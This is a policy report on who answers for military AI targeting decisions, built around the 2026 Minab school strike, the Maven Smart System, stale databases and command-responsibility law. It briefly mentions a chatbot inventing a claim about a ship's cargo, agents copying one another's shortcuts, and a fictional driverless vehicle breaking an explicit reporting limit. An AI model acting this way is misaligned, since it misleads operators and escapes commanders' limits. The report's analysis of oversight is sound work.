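# Human accountability for military AI decisions in connected systems

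## How armed forces use AI, and what it means to answer for a decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, plan operations, forecast repairs, translate intercepted messages and draft routine documents. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions but leave the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Either can contribute to a wrongful death or another serious failure, and it can then be hard to say who should answer for it, especially if several systems passed their outputs to one another before anyone gave an order.

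The *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, lists decision support among the most widespread military uses of AI. Many uses are far from any battlefield. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves supplies, cites more than 200 of them, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The Pentagon said in spring 2026 that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, Good Morning America reported in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Most of the public detail concerns the United States, though RUSI also names China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain among the countries whose forces have built AI into their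 targeting.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose an artillery commander orders fire on a farmhouse that an intelligence officer has marked as an enemy headquarters. The officer misread a map reference. A family lives in the house, and four people die.

Responsibility lies with the person or body to whom a decision and its results can rightly be attributed. Here that may be the officer who misread the map, the commander who fired without asking for a second look, or both. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The commander is accountable if a superior can demand an explanation of the strike and remove her from her post. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation. It would arise if a military court convicted the officer or the commander, or if the state owed the survivors money.

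Accountability, responsibility and liability do not always occur together. If an inquiry hears the commander's explanation and clears her, she was accountable for the strike but not responsible for the error. The state may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. If it pays the family as a gesture, with no legal duty to pay, it is not meeting a liability.

If a computer model replaces the intelligence officer, the commander can still explain herself to a superior and the state can still pay, but there is no longer one person who misread the map. The officer's place is taken by several people who never heard of the farmhouse: those at the contractor that trained the model, the government agency that supplied the images, and the software team that connected the model to the commander's screen.

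### From detection to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps. The table pairs each step with the kinds of AI task that RUSI lists for the targeting cycle.

| Step | What happens | What AI software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors, following the commander's priorities, pick up something that may be a target | Spot objects in drone and satellite images |
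| Fix | Staff confirm what it is and where it is, precisely enough to attack | Classify the object and merge data from different sensors |
| Track | Sensors keep the object in view; if they lose it, staff go back a step or two | Follow the object over time |
| Target | Staff choose an effect and a weapon, check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate harm to civilians and obtain approval | Propose courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate civilian harm |
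| Engage | Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator | Coordinate the forces that carry out the attack |
| Assess | Staff compare the result with the one they wanted and may recommend a second attack | Help to judge the damage |

The six steps describe what the Air Force calls dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that emerge while the day's operations are under way. Staff may have only minutes, so they save time by running steps in parallel. Planned attacks involve the same work at a slower pace, with detailed preparation usually starting about three days ahead. In both cases, most of the legal checking happens before the engage step.

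The level of command that approves an attack can also vary. A joint force commander can delegate the authority to the commander of the air forces, who can pass it down to the head of a combat operations team, while decisions on certain sensitive targets may stay above the joint force commander. Strikes therefore involved many people long before militaries used AI.

Armed forces can use a decision-support system at any of the six steps. An autonomous weapon carries out several of them itself. After launch, its sensors and software find, fix, track and engage a target, so human judgement about the attack has to come earlier. The Israeli Harpy drone could already detect and destroy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia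 deployed in February 2025, as autonomous.

### The person in the loop

Discussions of control usually focus on a person's role in this sequence. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, though in some systems only within a short time. The same machine can be used either way. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends partly on orders and policy, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons.

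Most AI that shapes strikes today is used before any weapon is fired. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes the deployment of decision-support systems as concentrated "upstream of the use of force", in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. The main reason is that armed forces collect far more material than their analysts can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Militaries can use software to sift this material without acquiring a new weapon, and because a person still formally makes the decision, the software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

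An AI model can influence a decision before anyone approves it, for example by flagging one vehicle and passing over another. The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person placed only at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on that last moment draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. She also separates three functions of decision-support software: describing a situation, predicting what will happen, and advising on what to do. Advice is closest to the decision, but a bad description can do as much damage because every later step builds on it.

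The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on an attacker.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they can expect harm to civilians that would be excessive beside the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
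- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to check their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

All three call for judgement. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but a person must still judge whether that number is excessive. The ICRC therefore holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, whatever tools they used. This means that some human must answer for the decision, but not which one when a dozen people and half a dozen programs contributed to what the decision-maker saw.

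### What "connected" means: the Maven Smart System

In this report, systems are connected when the output of one becomes the input of the next and different people or organisations look after each. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems feed one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. Faulty historical data appears to have led to the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, shows how many links such a process can have.

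Maven combines many streams of data on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS, and the number has since grown. The sources include drone video, radar and intercepted signals. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they also include troop records and supply status, so the platform already extends to administrative work.

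Computer-vision models search images and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A user selects the box and moves the detection into a workflow. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike. In the same program, the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel, choose one, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models, AI systems that work with text, let users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand.

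No single organisation runs all of this. The software company Palantir is the main integrator, the party that connects an AI system to a military organisation's data, equipment and procedures. Amazon hosts the platform. After 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, produced computer-vision models for it, while a separate Pentagon office paid for the licences. The weapons belong to the individual services, and NATO allies also use Maven. Accounts differ on whose system it is. A Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes calls it government-owned and contractor-operated, whereas Stanley introduced it as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a demonstration described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

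The parts also change while the system is in use. Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered Maven's text functions. It continued to do so after the company and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump gave federal agencies six months to phase it out. By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An investigator looking into a strike from that autumn would first have to establish which model was running at the time.

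### How Maven grew

The platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, at first for five of the combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that direct US operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

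The number of Maven users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's statement that it had passed 100,000 by September. In the war with Iran, which came between January and September, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

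CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. That may be right, but its figures measure pace and staffing, not how often the targets were correct. A cell of 20 also leaves far fewer people who have looked at any one target and could later explain why it was on the list.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives Maven its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, weapons and decision-makers across all the services and with allies. It remains unfinished, and in April 2025 government auditors found that the department still had no framework to guide it. For 2027 the Pentagon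 asked for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven.

A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status could, in theory, change it from a system that proposes targets for people to review into the place where targeting is done. The official called that "a big deal". In a later DefenseScoop article, an unnamed former senior defence official rejected the idea that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

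Feinberg's memo promised "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". These cover the programme's costs, testing and upkeep, but do not establish who answers for a strike. Even these are hard for outsiders to identify. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

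### Where responsibility could sit

Four main views have formed on who is responsible when a decision that passed through systems like these goes wrong.

- Commanders should answer for what their systems do, because they choose to use them and set the terms on which they operate.
- Some machine decisions leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible although the act would normally call for someone to answer.
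- Everyone who builds, connects and uses a system shares responsibility, each according to what they did and what they could have known or prevented.
- States and suppliers should answer as institutions, because they decide what to buy, sell and permit, and can pay compensation and change their practices in ways that no single officer or engineer can.

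## How an error passes through a connected system: the Minab school strike

Supporters of all four views can find evidence in the US missile strike of 28 February 2026 on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike, on the opening day of the war, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. The building had once been part of that base, and a US database still listed it as a military site. The listing reached a command headquarters and the Maven Smart System, and nobody corrected it before the strike.

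By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so some parts of the story are much better established than others. Satellite images, verified videos and lists of named victims show that the building was a school and that it was struck. The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. No other country in the war uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Almost everything known about what happened inside the US targeting process comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and their accounts do not all agree.

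### The strike and its victims

The school was sending its pupils home because war had broken out. According to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice of closure. One teacher was in the yard with her preschool class at about 11:16 a.m. when a missile hit the school steps. She said a second followed less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room.

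Most accounts report two missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's Education Ministry described three attacks. In July, the Associated Press still listed the number of munitions as an open question in its reconstruction of the strike, published by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

Counts of the dead also differ. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said staff could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. Early news reports, including *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore), relied on Iranian state media. US politicians later used figures from several sources, as in the senators' letter of 13 July (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

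| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157, including 123 children | Victims whom its researchers could name |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026, quoted by Airwars | 156, including 120 pupils | Official inquiry; replaced an earlier total of 168 and includes a fetus |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen and colleagues | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | Not explained |
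| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children | Not explained |
| US senators, in the letter from Senator Schiff's office | At least 175, including about 120 children | Other people's reports |

The two lowest totals deserve the most weight because the victims are named. At one stage of its work, Airwars had found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 victims. The prosecutor's earlier total was 168, and state media gave the same number for children alone, so some reports may have confused the two. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although much of the press called the school a girls' school.

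### A record that nobody updated

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times established from the images that workers also took down the watchtowers near the school, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The school was less than 100 yards from the base, according to Air Force Times. It had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* mentions an image from December 2025 that showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

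Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg reporting that one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. The remarks were in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and they never reached the people who planned the strike.

Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. Torpey mentions only "changes", while the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed* describes a note identifying the site as a school. A July 2026 letter from Senator Kaine's office refers to a warning that the school should come off the target list. The difference matters for blame because overlooking a remark about a new wall is a smaller mistake than overlooking a note that the site is a school.

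The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases were never connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

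Old data does not fully explain the error. The Los Angeles Times reported that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. According to The New York Times, the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. A commercial image from 2018 already shows a soccer pitch and playground markings, so someone may have had a picture of a school and still left the military label in place.

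Nobody has publicly identified a person whose job was to pass the analyst's remark from one system to the other. Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for reviewing the target afterwards. If no such procedures existed, the analyst did what the job required, and whoever left the two systems unconnected was responsible for the failure.

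### From the database to the missile

When the DIA passed its data to US Central Command, the "target coding" labelled the school as a military target, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. Central Command's officers then created the strike coordinates, and they were responsible for checking the information the intelligence agencies sent them. If DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times adds that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

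A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why [the building] was on the target list". Two Israeli officials told the newspaper that US forces had not discussed or cross-checked the target with Israel's military.

US doctrine provides for target vetting, an optional check by intelligence staff that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it began formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades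 of counterterrorism, and recalled having trouble filling such jobs as early as 2017.

In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation. Its sources said that senior commanders had received warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to verify old intelligence again. Two of the sources told CNN that the decision to bypass the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Pentagon has neither confirmed this account nor released anything that would refute it.

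The Defense Department's teams for protecting civilians had shrunk by roughly 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Torpey reports that no one on these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch. The pace of the first day also left everyone else less time to confirm what was there.

Once the missiles were launched, their accuracy did not protect the school. The damage was consistent with what The New York Times calls a precision strike, so the missiles appear to have hit where the planners aimed them.

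### What Maven and Claude contributed

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing its investigation.

Officials responded sooner through the press, telling The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a human mistake common in war. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar account from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In Germany, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

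The wider campaign used AI for targeting. Senior officials said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. None of these accounts links Claude to the Minab entry.

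Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg in September that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and that it came out as a recommended target for day one. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Torpey summarised the officials' account as a "cascade of preventable failures" that included bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some users had expected the software to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

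The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In March, officials were explaining the origin of the false information, which almost certainly came from people who had not updated a database. In September, they were also explaining why nobody stopped it. Even if Maven had no part in creating the error, it could have made the error less likely to be caught, by leaving less time for someone to look again and by giving users a reason to think the information had already been checked. The September account also had more evidence behind it, since the March sources spoke before the formal investigation was complete, but it rests on officials' descriptions of a document that outsiders cannot read.

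CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If senior commanders overrode on-screen alerts about old intelligence, the main failure was a decision by identifiable people. If users relied on Maven to produce alerts and none appeared, much of the failure was in how they had learned to use the software. Both could have happened at different desks, with the warnings visible in one system but not carried over into the next. The public evidence does not show who saw which screen.

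Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. But after the strike, the company added functions that search the intelligence for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible earlier, though it does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one. It seems that on 28 February some users thought the software was looking for contradictions, while Palantir regarded that as the government's job.

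### What the investigation has established

Bloomberg's sources said some US personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the formal study of what a strike hit and what effect it had. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran had hit the school. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), the Pentagon opened a formal investigation at about this time and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

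The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. On 19 May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper also called the case complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, which conflicts with the images of a separate, fenced-off building. An official later told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved many layers.

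By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance and said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had later fired the DIA's director. A US official told CNN that the third stage had not been ordered because the independent investigation was meant to replace it and the two could not run at the same time, though one of Cohen's sources said they could have.

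During the delay, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and might have used the information.

More than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July to demand the findings of the Pentagon's investigation and a plan to prevent another such strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the letter called the strike potentially the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

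Bloomberg's September sources said that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In the same week, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission judged that US forces had acted recklessly, which matters because criminal liability for a mistake depends on what the people involved knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that, given the duty of precaution, the strike could not be called a blameless mistake. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report and said that its own investigation was still open.

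### Old data that looks current

Minab is an unusually well-reported example of problems that can arise wherever one system feeds another. The simplest is that an old record looks the same as a new one. If another program imports a ten-year-old database entry reading "naval facility" and puts it on a map beside this morning's drone video, the user may reasonably assume that both are recent. Displaying the date when someone last confirmed each target would help. But if CNN's sources are right, a warning is not enough when commanders can ignore it without giving a reason.

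Information can also lose its provenance, the record of where it came from, who checked it and when. If a target code is passed on without the evidence for its conclusion, the next user cannot tell whether that conclusion came from last week's surveillance or from a guess in 2012. Copying makes this worse, because an analyst who finds the same label in three programs may count three sources when all three programs imported it from one database.

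Errors can pass through a connected system in this way without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

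AI can also add errors of its own. Torpey describes a separate case in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces came close to boarding the ship. At Minab there had been a real naval base, so an investigator could in principle trace the false entry to the time when it was true. An invented claim has no such history, and once someone has copied it into an intelligence summary, a reader has little to distinguish it from a report by a human source.

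### Changes that nobody announces

A connected system can go wrong even if all its data is current. Suppose an image model gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the next program passes on everything above 0.8. The people who chose that threshold tested it on the version of the model in use at the time. The supplier installs a new version that is better on average but tends to give higher scores. Weaker detections now pass the threshold, although nobody has changed the second program and no error message appears.

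Each team can truthfully report that its own part works. The supplier has improved the model, and the team running the next program has not changed that program. The fault lies in the connection between the two, so finding it is the integrator's job. The integrator could run the same test images through the whole chain after every change, but this works only if the supplier announces its changes.

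There is no public evidence that a silent update contributed to the Minab strike, but the functions Palantir added afterwards show how much can depend on the software version. Maven users now have some reason to expect the software to look for contradictions, but any who expected this in February were apparently mistaken. An officer moving between commands with different versions would need to know which one she was using.

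### Agents that copy one another

Errors can also spread between AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If several agents share a task, one can read another's work and adjust its own behaviour. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced an initiative for such agents after the reports on the school.

Treating such agents as independent is dangerous. An armed force might assign one agent to assess a target and a second to check the assessment, and count this as two independent opinions. If the second agent has seen the first take a shortcut, it may take the same one. Two agents built on the same model may also misread an image in the same way, even if neither sees the other's work. A supervisor who rejects the first bad answer should therefore not assume that doing so has corrected the others.

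### Why a second check may add little

A worked example shows how much independence matters. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any real targeting system.

If a process has five steps, each right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. If a single error is enough to spoil a case, about 96 of every 1,000 cases are flawed, even though each step looks reliable on its own.

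Adding a reviewer who catches 80% of flawed cases would leave about 19 of them. A second, equally good reviewer working from separate information would reduce that to about 4.

Suppose instead that the first step is looking up the site in a database, and that stale records cause all of that step's errors, about 20 of the 96 flawed cases. A reviewer who checks those 20 against the same database finds that they match its records, and so catches almost none of them. The reviewer still catches 80% of the other 76 and misses about 15. About 35 flawed cases therefore get through, nearly twice as many as with an independent check.

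| Review of 1,000 cases | Flawed cases left |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| One reviewer with separate information | 19 |
| Two reviewers with separate information | 4 |
| One reviewer who relies on the same record | 35 |
| Two reviewers who rely on the same record | 23 |

Adding more reviewers of the second kind soon stops helping. They all read the same wrong entry, so the total cannot fall below about 20, however many there are. Each additional signature still makes the target look better supported on paper.

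In a real process, a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, which would lower the first figure of 96. But 80% may be too high for a reviewer who has only minutes per target or is inclined to trust the software. The example also treats all errors as equally serious, though an error about who is in a building is much more serious than one in a fuel estimate.

The last two rows of the table most closely match what sources have described at Minab, where staff reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. A useful check would have needed other evidence, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website. Some targeting experts now want software to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would have shown a school in this case, and to send any mismatch to a person.

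## The view that commanders answer for what their systems do

On this view, the number of databases and programs involved in the strike on the Minab school does not change who should answer for it. People with authority chose to attack and decided how fast to work and what information to trust. Filler defends this view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), summarizing it as "responsibility follows authority". Filler argues that if AI seems to leave nobody answerable, an institution has let that happen, deliberately or through neglect.

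### The case for the view

The argument begins with the fact that machines cannot bear duties and courts cannot usefully punish them. The law professor Chris Jenks, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), considers this beyond reasonable debate. Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, finds it almost too obvious to state. Assaad writes in *Asia Times* that nobody asks whether a landmine was at fault, although no person controls a mine at its deadliest moment.

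On this view, people's decisions lie behind everything a machine does. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, discuss software that advises leaders on whether to go to war. They argue that if such software ever made that decision itself, it would be because somebody had allowed it to, after other people had designed, trained and installed it. They conclude that "the machine is at fault" cannot work as a defence.

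An Israeli strike in Gaza in late 2023 fits this argument well because people decided that the target was worth the expected deaths, even though software had supplied his location. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) recounts how Israeli forces used an experimental audio tool to estimate where Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, was. Officers approved an attack despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The attack killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

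On this view, commanders also cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody can predict what a complex system will do, because they have to foresee the effects of their weapons, within reason. Filler concludes that they may not use a system unless they can reliably understand it in the setting where they intend to use it. Suppose a program trained in cities flags certain behaviour as hostile, and a unit takes it to a farming district where the same behaviour is ordinary. The program still meets its specification, and the mistake belongs to whoever relied on its certification without considering the new setting. Filler sees no difference between trusting an algorithm without questioning it and ordering fire on an unverified report.

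Filler thinks commanders must also answer for rejecting an AI tool that would probably have spared civilians.

It is hard to decide how much a commander must understand. Filler asks for a working knowledge of the system's training data, blind spots, ways of failing and potential for performance drift. Jenks doubts that armed forces can inform every commander so well, particularly about a weapon that keeps learning new targets after its legal review. Assaad and Williams concede that it may be impossible to test such software realistically until someone acts on its advice. An officer using Maven can hardly know the condition of each of its many data sources. Applied strictly, Filler's rule would therefore forbid much of what armed forces now do. A looser version would let commanders rely on other people's assurances, and those people would then have to share the responsibility.

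The argument from human decisions also has a gap. It shows that investigators will always find people to question, but each of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

### Meaningful human command

Many governments and campaigners have looked to meaningful human control as a solution. This proposed standard requires that people understand each use of force, can direct it and can answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the standard requires the wrong kind of human involvement. They take control to mean that an operator watches the machine directly and can step in. In battle, an enemy can jam the operator's link to the machine, and waiting for the operator loses the speed that the military bought the machine for.

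Their alternative, meaningful human command, borrows from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. The machine acts by itself within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in a 2023 paper, where she proposed that commanders set limits in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

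Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the one with moderate cover, puts concealment ahead of speed and orders the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report it but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

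Considering command as well as control lets an investigator judge human conduct from when the order was given. The investigator can ask whether the order had a clear purpose, sensible limits and the right triggers for reporting back, even if nobody could have intervened later. This suits connected systems because the last person to press a button may have decided very little.

The story also shows a weakness in this view, because the vehicle broke an explicit limit and the commander approved only afterwards. If the soldier had died on the detour, it would be unclear whether the commander had given a poor order or the software had misread a good one. Hepworth and colleagues want to secure accountability at the level of the whole unit, which is hard to reconcile with one commander answering for everything. They also accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, cannot exist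 between a person and a machine. They judge that most of the other principles carry over, but largely on the basis of a story they wrote themselves. The story shows that the idea is coherent, but not that any existing machine could work this way.

### Command responsibility in law

Filler's argument is mainly moral and professional. Criminal law has a doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine first appeared in a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by the forces under them, suppress and report those that occur, and make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew, or had information that should have led them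 to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and who did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes these duties a basis for criminal liability. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three elements, all of which a prosecutor must prove.

- There was a superior and a subordinate. The superior must have had effective control, which the ICC's judges define as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities.
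- The superior knew of the crimes, or the law treats the superior as having known. For military commanders it is enough that they "should have known". Civilian superiors must have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes.
- The superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them or report them.

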